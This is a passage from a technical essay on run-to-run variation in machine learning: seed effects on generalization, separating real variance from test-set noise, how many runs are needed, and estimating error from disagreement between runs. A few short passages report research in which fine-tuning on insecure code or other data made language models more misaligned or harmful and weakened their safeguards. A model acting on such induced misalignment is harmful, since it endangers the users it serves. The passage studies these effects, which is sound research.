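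The best model was a vision transformer pretrained on captioned images and fine-tuned on squiggles. Its median accuracy over five runs was at least 96.7% on each of the three unfamiliar kinds of object. Four runs generalized almost perfectly, but the fifth did much worse on all three kinds. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on handwritten characters had a similar split, with three good runs and two poor ones. No other setup had such a clear gap between runs on all three tests.

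The order of the training examples alone can therefore determine whether a model finds the general solution. How often this happens is much less certain, because one poor run in five gives a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 72% for the true share of poor runs.

A larger experiment from November 2026 suggests that it may sometimes be wrong to ask whether the weights or the data order is responsible. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as code numbers, so the models had to learn the map from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models to calculate the angle between two lines joining cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest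 of the world, while the stress test mixed the two groups.

The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but the share of correct answers on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Choosing models by low pretraining loss would not have helped much in finding them, since the 27 models with the lowest loss included only two of the 15. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed.

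Yang and Park also took ten runs and paired their initial weights with one another's data orders. Good results depended on the particular combination of weights and data order. A run's original score didn't predict how well its weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other weights. These models are tiny and the task is artificial, but the experiment has far more pretraining runs than anyone could afford with a large language model.

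The point at which pretraining stops can also matter. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports an experiment in which different checkpoints from a pretraining run were each fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Some checkpoints became measurably more misaligned, while others became slightly safer. The experiment did not compare seeds, but repeating such fine-tuning from only one checkpoint does not test a factor that can reverse the result.

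### Bias across ten Pythia runs

The ten public runs of Pythia-410M allow a similar test on ordinary language models. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested these runs on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,677 sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other reverses it. The CrowS-Pairs score is the share of pairs for which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length, so 50% means no overall preference.

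Overall scores were fairly stable, ranging from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet. Scores for particular kinds of bias varied more. On CrowS-Pairs, the score for gender ranged from 56.9% to 61.3%, and the score for physical appearance from 45.8% to 65.3%. The variation in the physical appearance score may be largely noise, because there are only 72 pairs in that category and the highest and lowest scores differ by 14 pairs.

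Seeds 3 and 4, the two runs that trained badly, have the two lowest CrowS-Pairs scores. Without them, the range shrinks from 3.9 points to 2.0. Seed 3 is the closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs and seed 4 is the closest on StereoSet, so these runs may look less biased partly because they learned less about language in general. Their bias scores are also not evidence of underspecification, because their ordinary performance was poor.

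### Larger models

The classic results come from BERT and from old image networks. Tests with many seeds are harder to find for larger models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) says comparisons across several seeds are rare because even fine-tuning a large model is expensive.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter language model to reason in Greek, by training a small set of added weights with three seeds. Accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tried. They estimated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds for each version of the recipe. Yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, and the length of their reasoning hardly varied between them.

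Safety results can also be partly stable and partly unstable across runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each of several language models five times on each dataset, then measured how harmful their answers to unsafe requests were. Fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful, but the size of the increase was less predictable. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with a billion parameters scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. One run would have been enough to show that fine-tuning weakened this model's safeguards, but not to rank two datasets whose effects differed by a few hundredths.

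### Where the seed barely matters

Some experiments find very little difference between seeds, even on unfamiliar data. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) collected 15 tasks that use tables of records to make predictions, such as whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The test data come from a different group than the training data, such as another region or type of insurance. Accuracy was often much lower on the new group, but changing the seed barely affected the results, even though the seed also affected the search for good settings.

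The likely reason is that these tests don't set two equally good rules against each other. Across tasks and methods, ordinary accuracy and the change in answer frequencies together explained 99% of the variance in accuracy on the new group. If a disease is twice as common in the new group, every run has the same problem. This resembles the structural mismatch that D'Amour and colleagues distinguish from underspecification.

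Training can also determine the behaviour that the stress test measures. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on text altered to strengthen or weaken its preference for certain sentence patterns. The preference moved in the predicted direction with all five seeds. Behaviour that the training data clearly reward tends to be stable across runs, and chance has more influence on behaviour that the data leave open. The Greek reasoning above fits this explanation too, since the fine-tuning targeted it directly.

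Two other papers report similar results across runs, but each compared only three. *Advantageous Parameter Expansion Training Makes Better Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores between 42.8 and 43.2 for three fine-tunings of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but these are averages over several tasks, which can hide differences just as the overall HANS score does. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) gives better evidence of stability because it tests on unfamiliar images. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.7 points on each of eight image sets. Still, if one run in five generalizes badly, a set of three runs will include no bad ones about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). In Yang and Park's experiment, about one run in 19 generalized well, so a set of three would have had an 85% chance of including none of the good ones.

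A test that is too hard can also make runs look alike. On the passive sentences in HANS, average accuracy was 1%, which left almost no room for one run to do worse than another. The runs may still have differed in how close they came to the right answer. Including easier sentences of the same type, or recording the models' probabilities as well as their final answers, would help detect such differences.

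These explanations are easier to give after seeing the results than to use for predicting them. All 100 BERT models failed on passives, while their accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. One could reasonably have expected similar results on the two, since both require a model to work out who did what to whom, and the same shortcut gives the wrong answer to both.

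## Separating real differences from sampling noise

Two runs' scores may differ partly because of which examples happened to be in the test set. Before trying to explain why the runs generalize differently, a researcher should estimate how much of the difference would remain on a new test set.

### The case that seeds hardly matter

Keller Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* provides the strongest evidence that seed variation is mostly harmless. Jordan trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs (passes through the training data), with 60,000 runs of each length. The 64-epoch runs averaged 94.42% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. This gap looks important because the two best published methods were less than a point apart for most of CIFAR-10's history.

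To find out whether the lucky runs were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and compared each network's accuracy on both. If some networks were better than others, those that did well on the first half should also have done well on the second. They did after 4 epochs of training, but after 64 the correlation had almost disappeared. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Picking the best of 60,000 seeds would have barely improved accuracy on new images.

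The same pattern holds for individual images. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 22.0% of the networks would get both right. The actual figure was 21.8%. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from this kind of prediction by more than two percentage points. Each run therefore behaves like a series of weighted coin flips, one per image, with the same weights in every run. Simulating these flips gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, nearly all of the observed 0.149.

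### Estimating the true spread

The small remainder shows how much the runs really differ. Jordan proves that the following formula gives an unbiased estimate of distribution-wise variance, meaning that it is right on average over random test sets:

true variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [V − (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n²]

- n is the number of test examples.
- V is the variance between runs in error on the whole test set.
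- vᵢ is the variance between runs on example i alone. If a share e of the runs get that example wrong, vᵢ = e(1 − e).
- The sum divided by n² is the variance that the test set would show if errors on different examples were independent.
- The factor n/(n − 1) is a small correction, which for 10,000 examples is 1.0001.

The formula works because real differences in quality between runs make errors on different questions correlated. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and 10% of runs get each question wrong. Every vᵢ is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the independent part is 0.09/100 = 0.0009. If errors are independent, V is also 0.0009 and the estimate is zero. If instead one run in ten gets every question wrong and the others get every question right, V is 0.09 and the estimate is 100/99 × (0.09 − 0.0009) = 0.09, a true standard deviation of 30 points. Every question has the same 10% error rate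 in both cases, which differ only in how errors cluster within runs.

For the 64-epoch runs, correcting for sampling noise lowers the standard deviation from 0.149 points on the test set to an estimated 0.033, a twentyfold reduction in variance. For 4-epoch runs, the same correction lowers it only from 0.56 to 0.52 points. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raises the test-set standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but it raises the estimated true variance about fivefold.

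The main practical problem is that the formula often subtracts two nearly equal numbers. When real differences make up only 5% of the variance, as they do here, distinguishing them clearly from chance takes roughly 3,000 runs. With ten runs, the standard error of V is almost half of V, so the estimate can easily come out negative. With few runs, the formula can detect large real differences but can't show that there are none.

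### Predicting the noise from the error rate

For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan also derives a formula that needs no repeated runs. If the true variance is negligible, the variance between runs in test-set error is

variance ≈ error/(2n).

The derivation assumes class-wise calibration, which means, for example, that among inputs that 70% of runs label positive, 70% are positive. On these inputs, the average run is wrong 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. The variance between runs on each input is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, half the error rate. This ratio holds for any percentage, so the average variance per example is half the overall error rate. Averaging over n independent examples divides this variance by n.

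With 5% error and 10,000 test examples, the variance is 0.05/20,000 = 0.0000025, so the standard deviation is about 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points. Two runs would often differ by 0.2 points, and even a gap of 0.4 would not be unusual. The usual formula for the variance of a percentage, error × (1 − error)/n, gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points. This is too high because the formula treats all examples as equally hard, when most are easy enough that nearly every run gets them right.

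Jordan tested the new formula on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The formula predicted the spread almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). With more than two classes, the theory gives only a lower limit on the variance.

All of this concerns total error, but runs with the same total error can still make different mistakes, and they will if their errors are independent. For example, many pairs of runs will disagree on an image that 36% of networks classify correctly. When Jordan trained networks for 128 epochs, two with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test images on average. So the argument that variation between runs is harmless applies to average accuracy on familiar data, but not to the answer for a particular person's scan or loan application.

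### Where the differences are real

Jordan found two exceptions, unstable training and shifted test data. The table gives the estimated true standard deviation across 1,000 runs of each model, in percentage points.

| Model | Test data | True spread |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large | MRPC | 2.08 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-V2 (new photographs, collected to match ImageNet) | 0.071 |
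| ResNet-18 | ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) | 0.181 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

Fine-tuning BERT-Large is known to be unstable, and its test accuracy could vary by more than 15 points between runs. Almost all of this variation came from real differences between the trained models, whereas most of the variation in BERT-Base's accuracy was sampling noise.

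The ResNet-18 results matter more because nothing was wrong with the training. The same 1,000 networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs but clearly differed on sketches. With a true spread of 0.257 points, a group of 50 runs will typically include two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. These estimates also suggest that, in D'Amour and colleagues' results for a larger ResNet, the standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs is probably mostly sampling noise, while the 0.2 points on ObjectNet probably mostly reflects real differences.

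A run that does well on one distribution-shifted test set doesn't generally do better on others. Across runs, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was practically unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet. The only sizeable correlation was between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which both contain many sketch-like images. Accuracy on one explained only 14% of the variance in accuracy on the other.

Jordan doesn't claim to know why shifted data have this effect, but points to a theory from Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024). They analysed a simple model whose output depends more on its initial weights when the input is unlike any in the training data. The two-weight model of stars and moons behaves the same way, since its initial weights affect its output only when shape and location conflict.

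### Checking the HANS results

Sampling noise can't explain the results on HANS either. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced the dataset, which has 1,000 examples of each type of sentence pair. If errors are independent, the standard deviation of a score on 1,000 examples is at most √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, which it reaches when the model has a 50% chance of getting each example right.

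The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned scored between 0% and 66% on subject-object swaps, with a standard deviation of 17 points. If every model's true accuracy had been the average, 19%, sampling noise would have put nearly all the scores between about 16% and 22%. Sampling noise has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points here, so it accounts for less than 1% of the observed variance.

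In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT with ten seeds to find where this extra variance comes from. They split the variance in accuracy into the same two parts as Jordan's formula, one from each example's own variation and one from examples changing together. The table gives the square root of each part, in percentage points.

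| Test | Total spread | Each example on its own | Examples changing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ordinary test) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Stress test on numbers | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

On HANS, nearly all the variance comes from results on different examples changing together from run to run. HANS examples come from templates, and a model that gets one example from a template right tends to get the others right too, so 1,000 subject-object swaps are more like one repeated question than 1,000 separate ones. The 0.16 for MNLI could be chance, since there were only ten runs.

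Using test sentences from a single template makes the difference between runs easy to detect, but it limits what the score shows. A model that scores 66% on "The nurse thanked the pilot" sentences might do much better or worse on longer or more natural ones, and testing it on more sentences from the same template wouldn't show whether it does. Zhou and colleagues recommend more varied test sets and suggest reporting both parts of the variance.

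### Real differences on ordinary data

Runs can differ even with stable training and familiar data. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained an image generator 25 times and scored ten fresh sets of images from each network. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). Scores averaged 34.7, with a standard deviation of 0.14 within a network and 0.44 between networks. Generating more images from one network would reduce only the variation within it. As a share of the average score, the spread between networks hardly narrowed with larger models or longer training, staying between about 1% and 2%.

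Dufour and colleagues also repeated training 24 times with every random choice fixed, so that only hardware rounding differed. The weights usually ended up 5–6% apart, but the FID scores had a standard deviation of only 0.047, less than the variation within a network. In Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, rounding alone produced nearly the full spread in accuracy. The effect of small disturbances on the final score therefore seems to depend on the model and the measure.

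Results for language models vary by test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compares pairs of models that differ only in their training seed. More pairs differed significantly than chance would predict on nq, a question-answering test, but fewer did on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. So even if seed differences are just noise on one benchmark, a researcher can't assume they are on another.

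### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) applies Jordan's split test to a safety property. A network is *certifiably robust* on an input if a program can prove that no change to the input below a set size would alter the network's answer. Le and Cao trained ten small networks to classify MNIST digits and ten to detect frost in photographs of Mars. They then tried to certify each network on 100 test inputs, allowing five minutes per input.

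The MNIST networks had almost identical accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. But at one perturbation size, the share of inputs certified as robust averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The accuracies were bound to be similar because Le and Cao stopped each run once it reached 99.4% accuracy. This rule may also have made some runs longer than others, which could account for part of the variation in robustness.

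They then compared the first 50 inputs with the other 50. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 96.6% at every size of change tested, so networks that were more robust on one half tended to be more robust on the other. On the Mars images, the correlation ranged from 31.1% to 83.4%, so robustness on one half predicted robustness on the other much less reliably.

Le and Cao doubt that the choice of test inputs can explain the variation in robustness. The MNIST results support this, because sampling noise with 100 inputs is at most 5 points, far below the observed spread. The evidence is weaker for the Mars images, where the spread was only 4.9 to 6.3 points at five of the six sizes of change tested, so much of it could be noise. Ten networks are also too few to measure a correlation well. The 95% interval around the lowest Mars correlation, 31.1%, runs from about −40% to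 79%.

Le and Cao also point out that 11 papers on certified robustness reported improvements of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. This is a fair warning, but Le and Cao used only ordinary training for their own networks, and networks trained specifically to be robust might vary less.

### Allowing for both runs and examples

A comparison between two recipes is uncertain because other runs or other test examples might have given different results. Sellam and colleagues developed the *Multi-Bootstrap* to account for both. It draws runs at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the test examples, recalculates the difference between the recipes, and repeats the whole process many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign.

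"The MultiBERTs: BERT Reproductions for Robustness Analysis" uses the Multi-Bootstrap to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT. Both use text in which gendered pronouns have been randomly swapped. The first gives the 25 MultiBERTs some extra training on this text, and the second pretrains 25 new models on it from the start. On a test covering 60 occupations, the new models had a lower average bias correlation (0.192) than the models given extra training (0.256).

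| What they resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

The difference could easily be due to chance once we account for both the variation between runs and the small number of occupations. If we had considered only the variation between runs, we would have reported a highly significant improvement.

The extra training itself had a much clearer effect, lowering the bias correlation by 0.162 (p = 0.001, even after resampling both runs and occupations). Sellam and colleagues could compare each model with its own earlier version, so the large differences between seeds mostly cancelled out.

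Studies with a single run can't estimate the variation between runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that resampling the test questions shows how a result might change with other questions, but not with another training run. For its setups with only one run, the paper used the spread from setups that had several. This is better than assuming zero spread, but it assumes that results vary by similar amounts across the setups.

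### How many runs are needed?

The answer depends on what the researcher wants to know. To detect a difference Δ between the average scores of two recipes, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives the number of runs of each recipe as

2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ]²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The study's three seeds scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, so σ was about 4.4 points, which is how the researchers arrived at 11 runs for their 6.3-point effect. But three runs are a poor basis for estimating σ, whose 95% interval was 2.3 to 27.7 points. At the ends of that interval, the formula gives 3 runs or about 400.

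More test examples are a poor substitute for more runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, separates the variance into a part that comes from the training seed and parts that shrink with more testing. Suppose two recipes share their seeds, the true gap between them varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 4 points, and testing adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. By the study's formula, detecting an average gap of 5 points with 80% probability would take 7 runs of each recipe. With ten times as many test examples, it would still take 6.

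If a rare behaviour appears in a share p of training runs, the chance that it appears in none of k independent runs is (1 − p)ᵏ. For a behaviour that appears in 10% of runs, the chance of not seeing it in five runs is 0.9⁵ = 59%. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
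|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

Seeing a behaviour once is also much easier than measuring how common it is. If 3 of 29 runs show it, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency is about 2% to 27%.

These numbers assume that the test always detects the behaviour and never raises a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5% of normal runs, there is a 77% chance of at least one false alarm among 29 normal runs. A researcher who finds one unusual run should therefore retest that run on new examples before concluding that the recipe sometimes produces the behaviour.

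## Estimating test error from disagreement between runs

Measuring a run's error on new examples normally means paying someone to label them. Measuring how often two runs disagree needs no labels, because it only compares the runs' answers with each other. On data similar to the training data, the disagreement rate is often surprisingly close to the runs' error rate, so a researcher can sometimes use two runs and unlabelled inputs to estimate how often each run is wrong. The estimate fails when the runs make the same mistakes.

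### The finding

If two runs each get 10% of the test inputs wrong, their disagreement rate can range from 0%, when they make identical mistakes, to 20%, when their mistakes never overlap. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found that the disagreement rate is usually close to the error rate, or about 10% here.

Nakkiran and Bansal trained two classifiers of the same kind on separate sets of examples, then compared their answers on test inputs. They did this with ResNet-18 image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes), with kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples, and with decision trees on 92 small tasks. For all three kinds of classifier, the rate of disagreement roughly matched the test error, even when the classifiers were often wrong. All these classifiers fitted their training data perfectly,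 and Nakkiran and Bansal don't expect the same result from classifiers that don't.

Two runs that see different examples have an obvious reason to make different mistakes. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the disagreement rate between two runs nearly matches their test error even when both use the same examples and differ only by chance. The table gives the paper's averages over 100 ResNet-18 networks for each source of variation.

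| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training examples only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training examples and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

The errors are high because these networks were trained on only 10,000 images. For runs that shared their training data, the disagreement rate was about three percentage points lower than the error rate, so it slightly underestimated the error. In the other experiments, the error rate of such runs was typically between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement rate.

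Jiang and colleagues also varied settings such as network width and depth, and disagreement closely tracked the resulting changes in error, with R² generally above 0.85. Part of this correlation came from the large difference between networks trained with and without data augmentation. Within either group, R² was closer to 0.7, so disagreement is less reliable for ranking settings whose errors are similar.

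Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers fit the pattern too, with error and disagreement both at about 10%.

### Why the two rates can be equal

On real data, the disagreement rate between runs equals their error rate only on average. On some inputs the runs disagree much more often than they err, and on others much less. This rules out a simple explanation that Nakkiran and Bansal considered, in which every input is either easy, so that all runs get it right, or hard, so that every run guesses at random. The two rates would then be equal on every input, because on a hard input a run would match another run exactly as often as it matched the correct label.

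Jiang and colleagues explain the balance with a two-class proof. Consider all the inputs for which a share q of runs choose class 1. Two independent runs disagree on such an input if the first chooses class 1 and the second class 0, or the other way round. The probability of this is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Nothing so far depends on the correct answers. The error rate does, so the proof now needs an assumption, which is that class 1 is correct for a share q of these inputs. On those inputs, a run is wrong when it chooses class 0, which happens with probability 1 − q. On the remaining share, 1 − q, it is wrong when it chooses class 1, which happens with probability q. The expected error is therefore

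q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Of 100 inputs with q = 0.9, 90 belong to class 1 and 10 to class 0. On average, a run misclassifies 10% of the class 1 inputs, which is 9 mistakes, and 90% of the class 0 inputs, which is another 9. The error rate is therefore 18%, the same as the disagreement rate, 2 × 0.9 × 0.1.

The assumption is *class-wise calibration*, which Jordan's formula for the variance between runs also relies on. It requires that, among the inputs that a share q of runs assign to a class, a share q belong to that class, for every class and every q. The two rates are then equal for each such group of inputs, and so for the whole test set. Jiang and colleagues also prove the result for any number of classes, and under the weaker condition that calibration holds on average over the classes.

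The equality applies to groups of inputs, and the disagreement and error rates can be far apart on a single input. In the example, the error rate is 10% on each of the 90 class-1 inputs and 90% on each of the other ten, but two runs disagree on each input 18% of the time. The disagreement rate on one patient's scan is therefore not the probability that the diagnosis is wrong.

We can also work out what happens when calibration fails. If class 1 is correct for a share c of the inputs instead of q, the error rate exceeds the disagreement rate by

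(q − c)(2q − 1).

With q = 0.9 and c = 0.7, the runs still disagree on 18% of the inputs, but their error is 34%. Disagreement underestimates error when runs agree with each other more often than they are correct.

Calibration was good but imperfect in the experiments above. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between the disagreement rate and the test error is at most their measure of calibration error. For runs that differed only in initial weights, this limit was about 10 percentage points and the actual gap was 3. For runs that differed only in their training examples, the limit was 5 and the gap was 1.3.

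It remains unexplained why a single pair of runs usually gives a good estimate of test error. The proof concerns averages over many runs, and the combined votes of only two runs are very poorly calibrated.

### Checking calibration takes labels

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this reasoning is circular. Checking whether a 90% vote among runs is right 90% of the time requires labeled inputs, and anyone with those labels can measure the error directly. They also show that the theorem nearly restates its assumption. The disagreement rate is the error rate the runs would have if their vote shares were the true class probabilities, so assuming that the shares are accurate implies almost immediately that the disagreement rate equals the error rate.

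Good calibration on old, labelled data may not carry over to new data. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured calibration on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10, and on both test sets it got worse as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more. Assuming that calibration carries over is therefore least safe when disagreement is high, which is when a researcher most needs a good estimate.

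Jiang and colleagues accepted the main point in the final version of their paper. They write that a user who doesn't know in advance that calibration holds would need labelled test data, which would defeat the purpose. They add that calibration seems safe to assume on in-distribution data.

That reply is fair, but it leaves the method with much less practical value, since developers usually already have a labelled in-distribution test set. Still, Kirsch and Gal's own results show that disagreement can be more useful than the theory behind it. As calibration worsened, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement.

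The direct evidence on shifted data is mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained each ResNet-50 network on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested it on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement approximately matched error in nine of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

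The estimate was further off in D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 runs. Error and disagreement were both about 25% on ordinary photographs, but on ObjectNet the error was 74% and the disagreement rate only 51%. The rise in disagreement correctly indicated that the networks were doing much worse, but the disagreement rate underestimated their error by 23 points.

### Fine-tuned BERTs that share their mistakes

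Disagreement can also fail to match test error on data similar to the training data. The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned had an error of about 16% on ordinary MNLI sentence pairs. Two of them disagreed on only 6.9% of the pairs, so their disagreement underestimates the error by a factor of about 2.3.

On the 9,815 test examples, a typical model made about 1,570 mistakes, but two models disagreed on only about 680 examples. One reason for the gap is that all 100 models got the same 526 examples wrong, which adds to every model's error but adds little or nothing to disagreement. If the models also chose the same wrong label on each of these, their unanimous answers were right 92.5% of the time, while perfect calibration would require 100%.

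These 526 examples explain only part of the gap. A typical model still made about 1,040 mistakes on the other examples, well above 680, so the models must also have shared many mistakes on examples that only some of them got right.

The most likely cause is that all 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT and went through the fine-tuning data only three times, so they probably kept many of the same strengths and weaknesses. Some of the examples that every run got wrong require information that BERT may have lacked, such as how long a forearm is. Three passes may also have been too few to fit the training data perfectly, whereas Nakkiran and Bansal's classifiers did fit theirs perfectly.

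Mislabeled examples are another possible cause. McCoy and colleagues point out that some of the 526 examples arguably have the wrong label. If all 100 models give the sensible answer to a mislabeled example, the result is 100 errors and no disagreements.

Shared pretraining alone can't be enough to make disagreement between runs differ from test error, because the two mostly matched in Jiang and colleagues' pretrained image networks, often more closely than in networks trained from scratch. McCoy and colleagues used only one pretrained model, so their experiment doesn't separate the possible causes.

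### A shortcut that every run has learned

Disagreement is least informative when all the runs have learned the same shortcut. The 100 BERT models averaged 1% accuracy on the HANS passives where the lexical overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. HANS has only two possible answers, so two models disagree only when exactly one of them is right. Their average disagreement rate was therefore at most 2%, although their average error was 99%.

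HANS also includes sentence pairs on which the subsequence shortcut gives the right answer. The same models were right on 99% of these examples, so two models again disagreed on at most 2% of them on average. Someone without labels would have seen nearly complete agreement in both cases, even though almost every answer was wrong in the first and right in the second.

Labelling 20 of those passives would have been enough to expose the problem, which more runs of the same recipe would not have done. A model that is right on 1% of them has about a 98% chance of getting at most one right in a sample of 20.

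Even a partly shared shortcut can make the disagreement rate lower than the error rate. On a task with two answers, 2q(1 − q) never exceeds 50%, so the average disagreement rate can't match an error rate above 50%. On subject-object swaps, the BERT models' average error was 81%, but their average disagreement rate can't have been above 38%.

High disagreement is more informative than low disagreement. Two runs' disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates, so their average error must be at least half the disagreement rate. This holds on any data, whether or not the runs are calibrated. For the ResNet-50 runs on ObjectNet, 51% disagreement means an average error of at least 25.5%. Low disagreement doesn't put a similar upper limit on error, so on unfamiliar data it is weak evidence that the runs are right.

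### Agreement-on-the-line

A better method for shifted data estimates error from how agreement between runs changes from the old data to the new, without assuming that disagreement equals error.

Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that if we plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on a shifted test set, the points often lie close to a straight line. We can use this line to estimate a new model's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data, but fitting the line requires labels for the shifted data.

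In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted how often pairs of networks agree on familiar data against how often the same pairs agree on shifted data. When the networks' accuracies on the two kinds of data lie on a line, the agreement rates usually lie on almost the same line, and plotting the agreement rates requires no labels.

Both plots use the *probit transform*, which makes the relationship straighter. It turns a percentage into a number z such that this percentage of a standard normal distribution lies below z. So 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The fitted line has the form

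z(new data) = a × z(familiar data) + b.

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 84.1% of familiar inputs and 69.1% of new ones, which the transform turns into 1 and 0.5. A second pair agrees on 97.7% and 90.3%, which become 2 and 1.3. The line through these two points has slope a = 0.8 and intercept b = −0.3. If a network has 93.3% accuracy on labelled familiar data, the transform turns that into 1.5. The line gives 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.3 = 0.9 for the new data, and reversing the transform gives an estimated accuracy of 81.6%. In practice, a researcher would fit the line to many pairs.

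Baek and colleagues published the fitted lines for several shifts, so we can see how far off such an estimate would be. The next table uses both lines to predict the accuracy on each new test set of a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The agreement line gives the estimate that needs no new labels, and the accuracy line gives the typical true accuracy of such a network.

| New test set | Estimate from agreement | Typical true accuracy |
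|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected images) | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected images) | 87.6% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 with simulated fog | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 with simulated snow | 84.0% | 83.3% |

Three of the four estimates are within a point of the true value. On CIFAR-10.2, where the two lines had significantly different slopes, the estimate is four points too high.

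This simple version gives the same estimate to any two models with the same accuracy on familiar data, which is a serious weakness when comparing runs of one recipe. The 100 BERT models had nearly the same accuracy on MNLI, so any single line would give them nearly the same estimate on subject-object swaps, where their scores varied widely. It is also hard to fit a line to runs of one recipe, because their points cluster in one place. Baek and colleagues used networks with many different architectures and accuracies.

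Their second version also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the new data. For any two models,

average z(new accuracy) = z(new agreement) + a × [average z(familiar accuracy) − z(familiar agreement)].

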